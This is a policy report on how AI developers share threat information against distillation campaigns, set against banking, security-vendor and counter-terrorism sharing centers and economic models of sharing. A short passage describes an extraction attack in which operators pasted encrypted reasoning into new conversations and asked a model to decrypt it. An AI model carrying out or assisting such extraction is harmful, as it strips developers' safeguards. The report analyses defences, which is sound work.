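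Bloomberg wrote that the companies had "begun" working together, but information shared between companies had already helped corroborate some of Anthropic's February attributions. Anthropic did not say whether that information had passed through the Forum, so two companies may have exchanged it privately.

The last row of the table helps explain why people doubt that the effort is only about safety. The report mentions national security, but it also describes cheap imitations that could undercut American companies and take their customers. Both concerns can be sincere, but the agreement permits only uses that serve security, and a member with billions of dollars at stake has a reason to interpret "security" broadly.

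In the campaign that OpenAI described in its September post, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, then asked the model to decrypt it and write it out in plain text. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI said other AI models had the same vulnerability and that it had shared information about the incident with groups like the Forum.

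The encryption flaw is the clearest public example of information that suits the agreement. It counts as a vulnerability whatever the distillers wanted to copy, so members don't have to settle whether the campaign threatened public safety. Another developer can try the same trick on its own model and, if it works, block it in all future campaigns. OKDIARIO describes how OpenAI fixed the flaw in its GPT-6.2 models, which tie each piece of encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it.

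The value of the warning depended on when it arrived. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and says it had fully disrupted the operation by 28 July. In August, outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI. The company published its account on 30 September but didn't say when it had told the Forum. A warning in July would have given other developers two months to fix their models before the method became public, but if OpenAI waited until September, distillers could have been using the method on those models all summer.

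In November OpenAI added that it shares indicators with other model providers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI takes enforcement action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a marked increase over the summer. It is unclear how many of these accounts OpenAI shares details about, or whether it does so through the Forum.

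Numbers like these would be hard to handle under the Forum's approach. Meserole told Congress that channels for frontier AI risks should prioritise meaningful information over volume. That suits a report about an encryption flaw, which an engineer has to read and understand, but a single entry in a list of 20,000 banned accounts means little. The benefit comes from having software compare the whole list with another company's records within hours. The Forum mentions a technical system for confidential exchange but has not said whether it can make such comparisons.

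### What the Forum has reported about results

The Forum has given three general accounts of its progress. One of them, the *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026, says that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also says that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

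In May it called the first year's results promising and said the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. In his June testimony, Meserole listed the sharing mechanism among the Forum's achievements. He argued that the government should build on existing channels like this one, because he thought this would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions.

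These accounts contain no numbers and no examples specific enough for an outsider to check. The most concrete results concern jailbreaks and dangerous prompts, not distillation. That is understandable in the February update, which predates the Bloomberg report, but the May update is no more specific. In May the Forum promised to share more lessons over the coming months, but the next three briefs listed in its *Publications* are about AI agents, multilingual testing and biological tools.

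Four things in particular are not public:

- the text of the agreement, including its definitions and any penalties;
- how much information members share, and which of them share it;
- how quickly a warning from one member reaches the others;
- whether sharing has ever stopped an extraction campaign.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because distillers might learn from a detailed success story which of their methods the members have recognised. OpenAI presumably had this in mind when it told CyberScoop, Johnson's publication, that it was withholding further details of the July campaign "for security reasons". But distillers would learn very little from a count of warnings sent or the median time from detection to delivery. The Forum could publish both without naming a company or describing a method.

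Outside assessors have had little information about the agreement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, included it in an index of their practices and concluded that, for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, "details on implementation and use are unclear". The most recent company report the institute cites on this subject dates from October 2025, so it had not seen the Forum's 2026 accounts. The nine permitted uses, since made public, partly clarify how the agreement is used, but much less has been published about its implementation.

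The evidence that the agreement has affected distillation is therefore rather thin. Members do exchange information about distillation, and at least one flaw that OpenAI reported was relevant to other developers. But the claim that sharing has improved members' defences comes only from the Forum, which those members fund, and nobody has shown publicly that a distiller got less data because of the sharing. The claim may well be true, since warning other developers about a flaw takes little effort and can help them.

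### Companies outside the agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three conditions for membership. A company must intend to contribute, have a documented record of safety work, and show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Current members include three of the four developers whose models the US agencies name as targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run large cloud platforms, where they may see traffic that a model's developer cannot.

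The fourth developer is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled xAI's Grok 4 model, Moonshot used its coding model, and both Chinese companies also distilled Claude, GPT and Gemini models. xAI therefore probably has evidence about the same distillers that the Forum's members are trying to track. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared data on incidents or model failures with other companies. Such data differs somewhat from information on extraction, and xAI may have private contacts, but it is not part of the only formal agreement.

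Smaller developers will find the first membership condition hard to meet. They are less attractive to distillers, who want the best answers available, but they may have nobody whose job is to look for a campaign. A description of a known method would probably help them more than it would help Google, which has its own threat intelligence group, but they would have less to offer in return.

Routers and resellers are a more awkward case because they often know who the customer is. The agencies recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that pass requests between them. The Forum's members include model providers and cloud platforms, but no company whose main business is passing on requests. A legitimate router might agree to take part, though its customers could object. Inviting the proxy networks that sell concealment would make no sense, since they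 would pass any warning on to the distillers.

All six members are American. The agencies want information sharing to extend to allied nations, and a distiller that loses access to American models could turn to a good European or Asian one. Adding foreign members might raise a further legal problem, because export controls would presumably matter more if technical details of American models went to companies abroad. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control and antitrust law, and added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable".

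In February the Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. By May it was working to extend the arrangement to such companies and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. Neither statement names a participant or gives a date, and Meserole's June testimony doesn't mention the pilot.

Extending the arrangement to more companies would take money and staff. The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, and this also has to cover its work on biological risk, cybersecurity and safety frameworks. That may be enough, because the members' own security teams can do much of the work of sharing. But while six companies whose staff know one another can rely on personal trust and a few meetings, a group of thirty would need people to vet members and make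 sure that warnings reach somebody who can act on them.

Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may also soon divide their attention between it and a new body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies were planning a separate body for AI safety standards, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The article relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the new body would handle threat information.

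Admitting more companies would bring in more evidence, but each new recipient could leak it, and a distiller that learned what the members knew could change its methods. The Forum could vary access by sending descriptions of extraction methods to a wide group, including small developers, and sharing account and payment details only with the few companies that can match them against their own records. A leaked description would still help distillers but would not expose any company's customers.

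## How sharing centers work in cybersecurity

The Frontier Model Forum has only six members. Other industries share threat information among hundreds or thousands of companies, and the US government has proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) based on their approach. Banks have run such a center since 1999. Competing security vendors and social media platforms have since built variants, and parts of these may suit AI developers better.

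### Where the model came from

The idea of an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) comes from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63, 1998), which dealt with attacks on critical infrastructure such as banking, power and telecommunications. President Clinton told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of these systems to create a center for pooling information about vulnerabilities, intrusions and anomalies. The center would collect companies' reports, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and to a new FBI center. The government could also send warnings to companies through the center, and companies could still talk to the government directly.

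Clinton left the design of information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) to industry but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, as a model. An ISAC like the CDC would have technical experts but no power to regulate or enforce the law. That makes companies more willing to report break-ins, since few would volunteer details to a body that could fine them. Clinton also ordered studies of the legal liability that sharing might create, and of how to protect information that seems harmless in small pieces but is unwise to disclose in bulk.

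PDD-63 refers to a single information sharing center, and the division by sector came later. The IT Law Wiki's *Information Sharing and Analysis Center* incorrectly describes the directive as a request for one center per sector.

President Obama loosened the model in February 2015 with *Executive Order 13691*, which encouraged information sharing and analysis organizations (ISAOs). Companies can form these around a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a response to one emerging threat. Members can be public or private, and an ISAO can be run for profit. Existing ISACs could count as ISAOs, according to the White House. The order also provided for voluntary standards on contracts, procedures and privacy, and for the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide which ISAOs and members were eligible for security clearances.

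A few AI developers and cloud platforms worried about extraction campaigns would fit this description, so they need no new kind of organisation. They may not need a new center either, as the information technology sector's ISAC (IT-ISAC) argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Neither presidential text requires companies to share anything. In the 2015 Act, Congress gave legal protection to those that do.

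### One report's path through FS-ISAC

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is the sharing center for banks. A member bank might discover a fake login page that criminals are using to take over customers' accounts.

The bank decides whether to report this. If it does, its staff can enter the details in SHARE, the center's application for threat intelligence, or send them to the center's analysts. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022, ask for reports about events that affected the member, another financial institution or a supplier. Members discuss published news in a separate chat system, which keeps the news from crowding out first-hand reports.

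Software checks that the report comes from a member and extracts the indicators, such as the fake page's web address. It looks them up in commercial databases and earlier reports, and analysts assess the submission. If another bank reported the same address last week, the analysts can connect the two cases without telling either bank who the other is. The center then sends an alert without the bank's name, unless the bank has agreed to be named.

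Each alert has a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label that determines who may see it. The table lists FS-ISAC's four labels. The last column is only an illustration, since FS-ISAC does not deal with distillation.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use for an extraction campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the recipients that the source has specified | A suspected distiller's payment details |
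| Amber | Staff of member firms who need it, and service providers bound to confidentiality | The template behind a set of prompts |
| Green | Members, peers and trusted partners, but not through public channels | A description of an extraction method |
| White | Anyone | A published report |

Information without a label counts as amber, so forgetting to choose one does not expose a member. Companies that leave the center remain bound by the labels. Other centers use slightly different sets of labels. RH-ISAC's *Data Handling Policy*, from the retail and hospitality industry's center, lists five because the newer version of the protocol adds a stricter form of amber that keeps information inside the recipient's own organisation.

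A label restricts who can read a report but does little to govern how they use it, which is a serious gap for competitors. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, an older version of the standard from the international association of incident response teams, states that the protocol was not designed to restrict action or handle licensing terms.

AI developers would therefore need a second rule about use, like the Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted purposes. CI-ISAC, an Australian center for critical infrastructure, has a shorter one. *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) forbids anyone in its community to use anything they obtain through the center to gain a competitive advantage over others in the community. This covers more than a list of purposes can, but a company would struggle to prove that a competitor had broken it.

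Alerts are written for people, but a bank's security software needs the indicators in a format it can read. STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression) is a standard format for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol for moving those descriptions between computers. OASIS, a standards body, approved the current versions of both.

In STIX, the fake login page becomes an indicator record, which contains a pattern to search for, the date the pattern becomes valid and, optionally, an expiry date. A second record can describe the criminals' campaign, and a third can link the two so that the recipient knows why the address is suspicious. The records can also carry the TLP label. Another bank's software connects to a TAXII server, requests everything added since its last connection, and can block the address without anyone retyping it.

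AI developers could use this system with small changes. Expiry dates are especially useful for a distiller's accounts, which may be out of use within hours. STIX has standard types for network addresses, domain names and user accounts, but not for prompt templates or payment cards. It allows extensions, and six companies could agree on one fairly quickly. It would be harder for them to agree on how much evidence to require before adding an account to the feed.

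FS-ISAC gives a member's report to government agencies only with that member's explicit permission. Regulators' staff may not use its channels unless they are specially authorised and need the information for a purpose such as protecting the regulator's own systems. The center runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators. AI developers could adopt the same division, since a developer is more likely to admit that distillers have beaten its safeguards if its regulator cannot read the report.

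### Who pays for a center and who runs it

FS-ISAC's members elect its board, according to its *Who we are*. They also fund the organization through annual dues, which it sets by each firm's exposure to cyber risk, judged by criteria such as assets, revenue and clearing customers. US community institutions and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only critical alerts.

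A center that depends on public money is more exposed to budget cuts. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, moved to membership fees after federal funding cuts. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* concludes that the change had a minimal effect on the quality of its threat intelligence, but the Center runs the Multi-State ISAC and has an interest in reassuring fee-paying members. Frontier developers could easily fund a center themselves, but small AI companies would then depend on the largest ones to fund the center and probably to set its priorities.

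*Defending Against Cyber Threats* (Daniel, 2018) reports that FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing center, had over 7,000 members in 38 countries in 2018. Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, was then running the Cyber Threat Alliance, the security vendors' sharing body. He told senators that the largest banks had better security teams than some small security companies, while many regional banks were still struggling. When members' abilities vary this much, a few strong firms can supply warnings that thousands of weaker ones could not have produced.

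Daniel also described a group inside FS-ISAC in which the eight largest US banks worked on risks to the whole financial system. These banks are a closer precedent for frontier developers than the other 7,000 members because they are large competitors that worked together even though they had capable security teams.

### What AI developers could take from a sector ISAC

A neutral analyst is probably the most useful feature of cybersecurity sharing centers for AI developers to copy. The analyst could compare two developers' lists of suspicious accounts and tell each only about the matches. Private set intersection does this for identifiers that match exactly, but an analyst can also notice that two differently worded prompts serve the same purpose. The developers would have to trust the center's staff and security, because its records would be valuable to any distiller.

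Removing the sender's name from a report would protect the sender much less among six AI developers than among 7,000 banks. An unsigned report about a fake login page could come from almost any bank, but each developer would know that a report came from one of the other five, and the contents will often identify which. For example, only Anthropic would report prompts that try to persuade Claude Code it is a MiniMax product. A small center should assume that members will recognise each other's reports, and rely instead on rules about how members may use them.

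A small membership would limit coverage less in a sharing center for AI developers than in one for banks. A bank needs many other members because criminals can try the same trick on thousands of institutions, and any of them might see it first. The known extraction campaigns concentrate on a few American developers, so a center with those developers, the main cloud platforms and some routers could cover much of the relevant traffic.

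The difference in what attackers take is harder to deal with. Stealing money from one bank does not usually affect another bank's products. A distiller takes the capabilities on which AI developers compete, so a detailed report also shows competitors which of a model's abilities are worth copying and where its defences fail. The suspects may also be large paying customers. Bank fraud suspects may be customers too, but banks' reports rarely show competitors how to improve their own products.

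### The Cyber Threat Alliance

Security vendors are closer to the situation of AI developers, because they compete directly and threat information is part of what they sell. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec began sharing it in 2014 under a handshake agreement, according to Unit 42's *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*. They made the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) a formal non-profit in 2017, when Cisco and Check Point joined as founding members. The alliance had 17 members a year later and was still admitting new ones in September 2026, when Ikusi joined (Ikusi, 2026).

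Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance must keep contributing to keep their access. Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017) describes the original formula, which required each member to earn at least 10,000 points a day. Members earned 5 points for each observable (a technical trace such as a network address or a malicious file) that the alliance had not seen before. They earned 10 points for each piece of context, such as the group suspected of using the observable.

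A member that sent only addresses without context would have needed 2,000 new ones a day. An address with three pieces of context earned 35 points, so 286 a day were enough. This reward for adding context may have had some effect, because by 2023 members were sharing about 11 million observables a month with an average of three pieces of context each, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone* (2023). The alliance has since changed at least some details of the requirement, and SOCRadar, an affiliate member, describes a weekly minimum.

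Requiring members to contribute a minimum amount of information addresses free riding, which is a bigger danger in a small group. One bank among 7,000 can read alerts without contributing and go unnoticed, but if two of six developers do this, the other four may stop contributing. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement has no such requirement.

The points system would not work well for AI developers. Security vendors see attacks on their customers constantly, so they can meet a quota with real material. A developer might find two extraction campaigns in one month and none in the next, and a daily quota would tempt it to report weak suspicions about innocent customers. A deadline would suit developers better. They could agree, for example, to report any campaign above a certain size within 48 hours of confirming it, so a month without campaigns would not count against them.

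The alliance's privacy rule would also need to change. SOCRadar says that members must leave out personally identifiable information. Another vendor can use a malicious file without anyone's name attached, but the best way to connect an extraction campaign's accounts at two companies is through account and payment details, which the rule excludes.

In *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), a Palo Alto Networks podcast interview, Daniel argued that competitors accept the arrangement because almost none of them make their money from selling indicators. He said vendors compete on what they do with the information, so a larger common pool improves everyone's products and moves the competition to technology and service.

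The first half of this argument applies even more strongly to AI developers, which don't sell lists of distillers. The second half is weaker for them. A vendor that receives better threat information can offer its customers better protection the next day, but a developer's customers mostly choose a model for its abilities and price, so better defences against distillation bring in little new business. A developer with unusually good defences may even benefit a little when distillers move to a competitor's model.

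Several of the alliance's other practices could work in a small group that shares data only occasionally. Its staff open every meeting with a statement on antitrust compliance, and members do not discuss prices, products or future plans. Governments cannot be members, a rule Daniel said was meant to keep the alliance from appearing to do their bidding. Members have also agreed not to use newly disclosed flaws in competitors' products in their sales pitches. AI developers could benefit from a similar promise, because a company that reports a successful extraction admits that its safeguards failed.

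Members also share research with each other under embargo a few days before publishing it, so the others can prepare defences. An embargo would have suited the encryption flaw that OpenAI found in July 2026. Embargoes work because members who break them lose the others' trust, and in a group of six it may be easier to identify who broke one.

The alliance also holds calls during emergencies. When the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017, everyone assumed that it arrived by email. Daniel recalled that on a joint call, the vendors discovered that none of them had found such an email, so they began to look for another way it could have spread. A single vendor could not have ruled out email, because it might have missed the messages. AI developers could compare findings in the same way to check whether a distiller they have blocked has stopped or moved to another developer's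 model.

### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of terrorist images and videos in December 2016. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which later became an independent non-profit. Member companies fund the forum and sit on its board, while governments and civil society groups advise it.

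The platforms share hashes rather than the material itself. For pictures and video they mostly use perceptual hashes, which stay almost the same when someone changes a few pixels, unlike the file hashes used for malicious software. PDQ, a method that Facebook released in 2019, turns a picture into 256 bits and treats two pictures as a match if only a few dozen bits differ. This catches many resized or compressed copies, but heavier editing can still prevent a match. After the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019, the companies shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct videos related to them.

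Each platform decides what to do when it finds a match. One may delete the video while another leaves it up because a news programme is showing part of it. The hashes have labels for the type of content, and members can record that they disagree with an entry.

Sharing signals but leaving each member to decide how to act on them would also work well for AI developers. A developer could tell the group that an account matched a known campaign, and each recipient would check its own records before banning anyone. This works as well with six companies as with sixty. FS-ISAC's rules similarly leave each member to judge what shared information means for its own purchasing, and they forbid using the center's forums to recommend boycotts.

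The matching technology is harder to adapt. Developers could convert prompts into lists of numbers that change little when someone rewords the text, roughly as a perceptual hash does for pictures. But someone who has these numbers can sometimes reconstruct much of the text, so sharing them could expose customers' prompts. A match would also be weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because a request for help with data analysis is usually legitimate, while a copy of an execution video is a reason for concern on almost any platform.

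Platforms also have little commercial reason to keep terrorist videos. They do not compete to host them, and removing one rarely loses them a valuable customer. A developer that acts on a false match may cut off a company that spends millions of dollars a year, and a competitor would gladly take that business. A developer might therefore suspect that a competitor was too quick to flag the developer's customers, a worry platforms do not have about terrorist videos.

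Letting each company decide how to respond to a match protects people only if someone at the company reviews it. A platform with millions of uploads has good reason to automate its response, and then one company's error can spread to all the others. Civil liberties groups have objected that outsiders cannot inspect the database to see how often this happens. A shared list of suspected distillers would be at least as secret, so a customer banned by three developers in one week might never learn that all three had relied on the same mistaken entry.

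## What threat sharing has achieved and why firms hold back

Companies in other industries have shared threat information since 1999, but researchers have measured only modest benefits. This is partly because the company that shares a finding bears the burden of sharing it, while other companies get most of the benefit.

### The incentive to take without giving

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each have a finding about an extraction campaign. Sharing a finding costs its owner 3, which covers staff time, legal review and the embarrassment of admitting a failure. The finding is worth 5 to the other developer. (The units don't matter.)

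| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | Each gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Neither gains anything |

A is better off by 3 if it withholds, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither shares, and both miss out on a gain of 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Lowering the cost of sharing doesn't solve the problem. If the cost fell from 3 to 1, each developer would gain 4 from mutual sharing but could still save 1 by keeping quiet. Laws that protect companies from liability for sharing, such as the 2015 Act, therefore remove a reason to refuse but don't give companies a reason to share.

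Dealing with each other repeatedly can give developers a reason to share. Suppose each developer shares until the other withholds, then stops for good. A developer that withholds gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps sharing gets 2 every round. If the chance of another round is always p, the expected total from sharing is 2/(1 − p), which is at least 5 when p is 60 per cent or more.

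That calculation assumes that B notices at once. If A can withhold twice before B reacts, p has to be about 77 per cent. In practice B may take much longer to notice, because a developer that hears nothing from a competitor can't tell whether the competitor found nothing or withheld what it found.

A trusted intermediary could hold two developers' findings and release them only when both have arrived. A developer that withheld its findings would then receive none, so each would do better to share if it expected the other to. If one expected the other to withhold, it would have no reason to prepare a report, so the exchange could still fail to start. The Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum contribution similarly encourages sharing over time, although a member can meet it with weak findings and keep its best ones.

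### Two economic models of sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, reached an equally pessimistic result without assuming that sharing costs anything. In their model, two firms each have confidential data to protect. Each firm chooses its security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. When one firm shares a fraction of its security work, the other benefits.

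In the simplest version, a dollar of shared work protects the partner as well as a dollar of the partner's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone, and both now share half their work. Each cuts its spending by a third, to $6.67 million, and stays exactly as secure as before because it gets the equivalent of another $3.33 million from its partner.

So a sharing scheme can succeed in cutting firms' costs without preventing any more breaches. In more general versions of the model, sharing can raise or lower security, but it always reduces each firm's total cost. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm lets its chance of a breach rise from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent because its savings on security outweigh the added risk. An AI developer that received good warnings from its competitors might likewise assign fewer people to look for distillers.

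These gains depend on somebody enforcing the agreement. Gordon and colleagues find that when each firm can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (where neither firm can do better by changing its own choice) is for both to share nothing. If one firm shares more, the other spends less on its own security and then has less to share in return.

The paper's proposed remedy is to charge each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and to pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect under full sharing. Each firm would then care about the other members' breaches as much as its own. If everyone behaved as intended, the charges and subsidies would cancel out on average. But the sharing body would have to know what each breach cost, and for distillation, nobody can estimate even roughly what a successful campaign costs the developer.

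Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more hopeful, because they take customers into account. In their model, two firms with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing is risky, since news of a firm's breaches may leak and drive customers away. But when one firm shares information, customers have more confidence in the other firm's security, so demand for the other firm's product rises.

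In the model, a firm can gain from sharing information that strengthens a competitor's demand, because the competitor then raises its prices and the firm faces less pressure to cut its own. Firms therefore share more when their products are close substitutes, because price competition hurts them most then. Large firms share more than small ones. If one firm commits first, the other follows, and both earn more than if they had decided at the same time. Even so, they share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the level that would be best for society is higher still.

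All of this depends on how sharing affects customer demand. Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm shares anything if sharing lowers demand. Their leading example is security software, where a buyer such as Procter & Gamble gets a better product when vendors pool what they know. AI developers' customers have little reason to care about defences against distillation, so sharing probably raises demand by close to zero. The 2003 model is therefore the better guide to the developers' behaviour.

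In the second model, firms also have less reason to help each other when shared information lowers costs that grow with sales, because a competitor whose cost per unit falls can afford to cut its prices. Screening for distillation is partly a cost of this kind, since developers have to check each additional query.

### When a competitor gains from the copying

Gordon and colleagues assume that a firm gains nothing when its partner suffers a breach, and note that such a gain would discourage sharing. Among AI developers, the effect of a partner's breach on the firm may be the most important consideration, and it could either discourage or encourage sharing.

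Suppose A would gain 2 if distillers copied B's model, perhaps because B would lose its lead in coding. A gives up that gain when it warns B, so sharing now leaves A worse off by 5. If B is in the same position, neither gains from mutual sharing. If the gain is larger than 2, both are better off when nobody shares. Repeated dealing can't help in that case, because there is no joint benefit to preserve.

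But a model distilled from B's outputs may also take customers from A. If A expects to lose 4 that way, and a warning that prevents the loss costs 3, A should warn B even if B never warns A in return. For example, a cheap coding model trained on Claude's answers competes with OpenAI's and Google's coding products as well as Anthropic's. This shared harm seems likely to outweigh the private gain from withholding a warning when the distiller sells to the same customers as everyone else. That is less clear when the distiller copies the one skill that sets a particular developer apart.

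A report about a campaign also reveals how well the reporting developer detects them. The number of exchanges shows how much a distiller collected before anyone stopped it, and the date of the earliest one shows how long that took. If a developer's reports always mention payment cards and never the timing of requests, a competitor can guess that the developer doesn't monitor timing. Developers with the weakest detection have the most to hide, but other developers most need to hear about their experience, because distillers have a reason to go where detection is weak.

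An intermediary could remove the volume and the method of detection from a report before passing it on. The dates are harder to leave out because a recipient needs them to search its own records.

### How little threat feeds overlap

The best measurements of threat information come from studies of feeds, which are lists of indicators that companies buy, exchange or download. If two feeds about the same threat contain mostly different entries, each is missing a lot.

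Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of network addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Among addresses listed for scanning the internet for weak points, 73 per cent appeared in only one feed. So did 88 per cent of those listed for trying to guess passwords, and over 97 per cent of those connected with botnets, malware, spam and the exploitation of software flaws. Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of companies share data, supplied 944,257 hashes of malicious files, almost none of which appeared in the other seven hash feeds.

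Low overlap could mean that the feeds complement one another, so Li and colleagues also compared the scanning feeds with an independent record from a network telescope. This is a block of about 16 million mostly unused addresses, where incoming traffic usually indicates scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the feeds combined listed under 2 per cent of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10 per cent.

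The feeds also contained errors. Of the 47 address feeds, 33 listed at least one address that was unreachable on the public internet when it appeared. Some feeds included addresses belonging to GitHub or Dropbox, so a company that automatically blocked every address on them would have cut its staff off from ordinary services.

Expensive feeds have the same problem. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared feeds from two leading vendors in a market where such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The licences forbid customers to share the data, so one researcher became an intern at a company that subscribed to both feeds. The vendors used different names for the same hackers, so the researchers had to match them, and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to follow. On average, only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators for a group appeared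 in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator.

When the two vendors did report the same indicator, the slower one was on average more than a month behind. This figure is rough because it is based on only a few dozen shared indicators. The overlap figures are more reliable, although the study covered only some of each vendor's subject areas.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence. Most cared more about saving their analysts' time than about missing threats, so they valued small, well-chosen feeds. One, who led a threat intelligence team at an oil and gas company, said other companies in the sector quite often had information before the paid providers did. This is one person's experience, but it suggests a small group of similar companies can do better than a large commercial service.

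### A community of 4,000 volunteers

The opposite approach is to let almost anyone contribute. Early in the pandemic, security professionals formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect web domains that criminals were using to exploit the crisis, and published a free blocklist. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) followed the coalition in *Helping hands*. It had over 4,000 members and was the largest volunteer community of its kind they knew of.

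Most of what the coalition published came from existing industry sources. Its software checked members' submissions against VirusTotal, a service that compiles results from many security products, and often rejected domains that too few of those products had flagged as malicious. This kept wrongly listed domains rare, but it also removed much of what the volunteers had found themselves, and the list filled up with ordinary phishing domains. According to *Helping hands*, only 1.4 to 3.6 per cent of the domains on the list were related to COVID-19.

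The small portion related to COVID-19 was the valuable part, because existing detection systems covered only 25.1 per cent of those domains, compared with 58.4 per cent of the whole list.

AI developers could easily repeat the coalition's mistake. Having a second developer confirm a suspicion is useful before anyone bans an account, but if the group also required confirmation before sharing the suspicion, it would lose findings that only one developer could make. The group could instead share unconfirmed findings and clearly label them as such.

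### The government's automated exchange

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which started in 2016, has had trouble with volume and quality. It automatically passes indicators between companies and government agencies. Taking part is free and doesn't require contributing anything. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has audited the programme several times.

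The 2020 audit found that participation and the volume of information had grown, but the quality had improved little, partly because few participants shared their own indicators. The payoff example predicts this result for a service that participants can use for free without contributing. In 2022 the inspector general reported that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

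The 2024 audit also found that the number of indicators shared through the programme fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. One cause was that an important federal contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns. Protection probably fell by much less, because many of the indicators had been of little use. Still, the national programme depended heavily on one source, and a group of six AI developers would be even more exposed if its most active member left.

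### The lapse of October 2025

If fear of lawsuits holds companies back, sharing should have dropped when the 2015 Act lapsed on 1 October 2025, the day the federal government shut down. Congress restored the law about six weeks later. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the lapse appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, but gives no figures. In the same article, the chief executive of the security company Mimecast says that organisations operate in isolation without such protection, though little in the article's account of the lapse supports that claim.

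The lapse was a poor test, however. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law, or because their contracts with sharing centers already covered most of what they did. Six weeks is also a short time for a legal department to rewrite its policies. Companies might behave differently if they believed the protection was gone for good. CISA and the sharing centers could improve on this evidence by publishing weekly counts of what members shared before, during and after the lapse.

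### Few targets and a returning attacker

Sharing should be more useful against extraction campaigns than it was in most of these cases. The scanning feeds missed nearly everything because their sensors covered a tiny part of the internet, but a few developers, cloud platforms and routers already hold much of the evidence about distillers.

The distillers also come back for new models, and some target several developers. The chance that two developers will need each other's help again is therefore probably well above the 60 per cent in the payoff example. Withholding information may also be easier to notice, because a developer that uncovers a campaign on its own platform can ask why a competitor hit by the same attacker said nothing.

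The study of paid feeds suggests that developers may find few exact matches in their data even when, like the two vendors, they are tracking the same organisation. A distiller can register separately with each developer. Proxy networks may be an exception, since a reseller that offers several companies' models has little reason to use a different payment card or server for each.

Delay matters more for lists of distillation accounts than for most of the feeds, because the accounts may last only hours. A list that arrived as late as the slower vendor's indicators would be useless for blocking them.

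The developers are also unlikely to benefit equally. Suppose distillers target A most often and A is excellent at detecting them, so its findings are worth 5 to B, while B's are worth only 2 to A. If each developer still loses 3 by sharing, A ends every round 1 worse off, even if B always shares in return. Repeated dealing alone therefore gives A no reason to continue. A would need another reason, such as the harm it suffers when distillers copy B's model, or the help a joint effort gives it in Washington.

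Developers could find out with fairly little effort whether the exchange is worthwhile. *Helping hands* measured how many of the coalition's domains existing systems already covered, and a developer could do the same with a competitor's list. It would count the accounts and methods on the list that its own detectors had missed and its staff confirmed after an independent review. No developer has published such a count.

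## Proposals for an AI information sharing and analysis center

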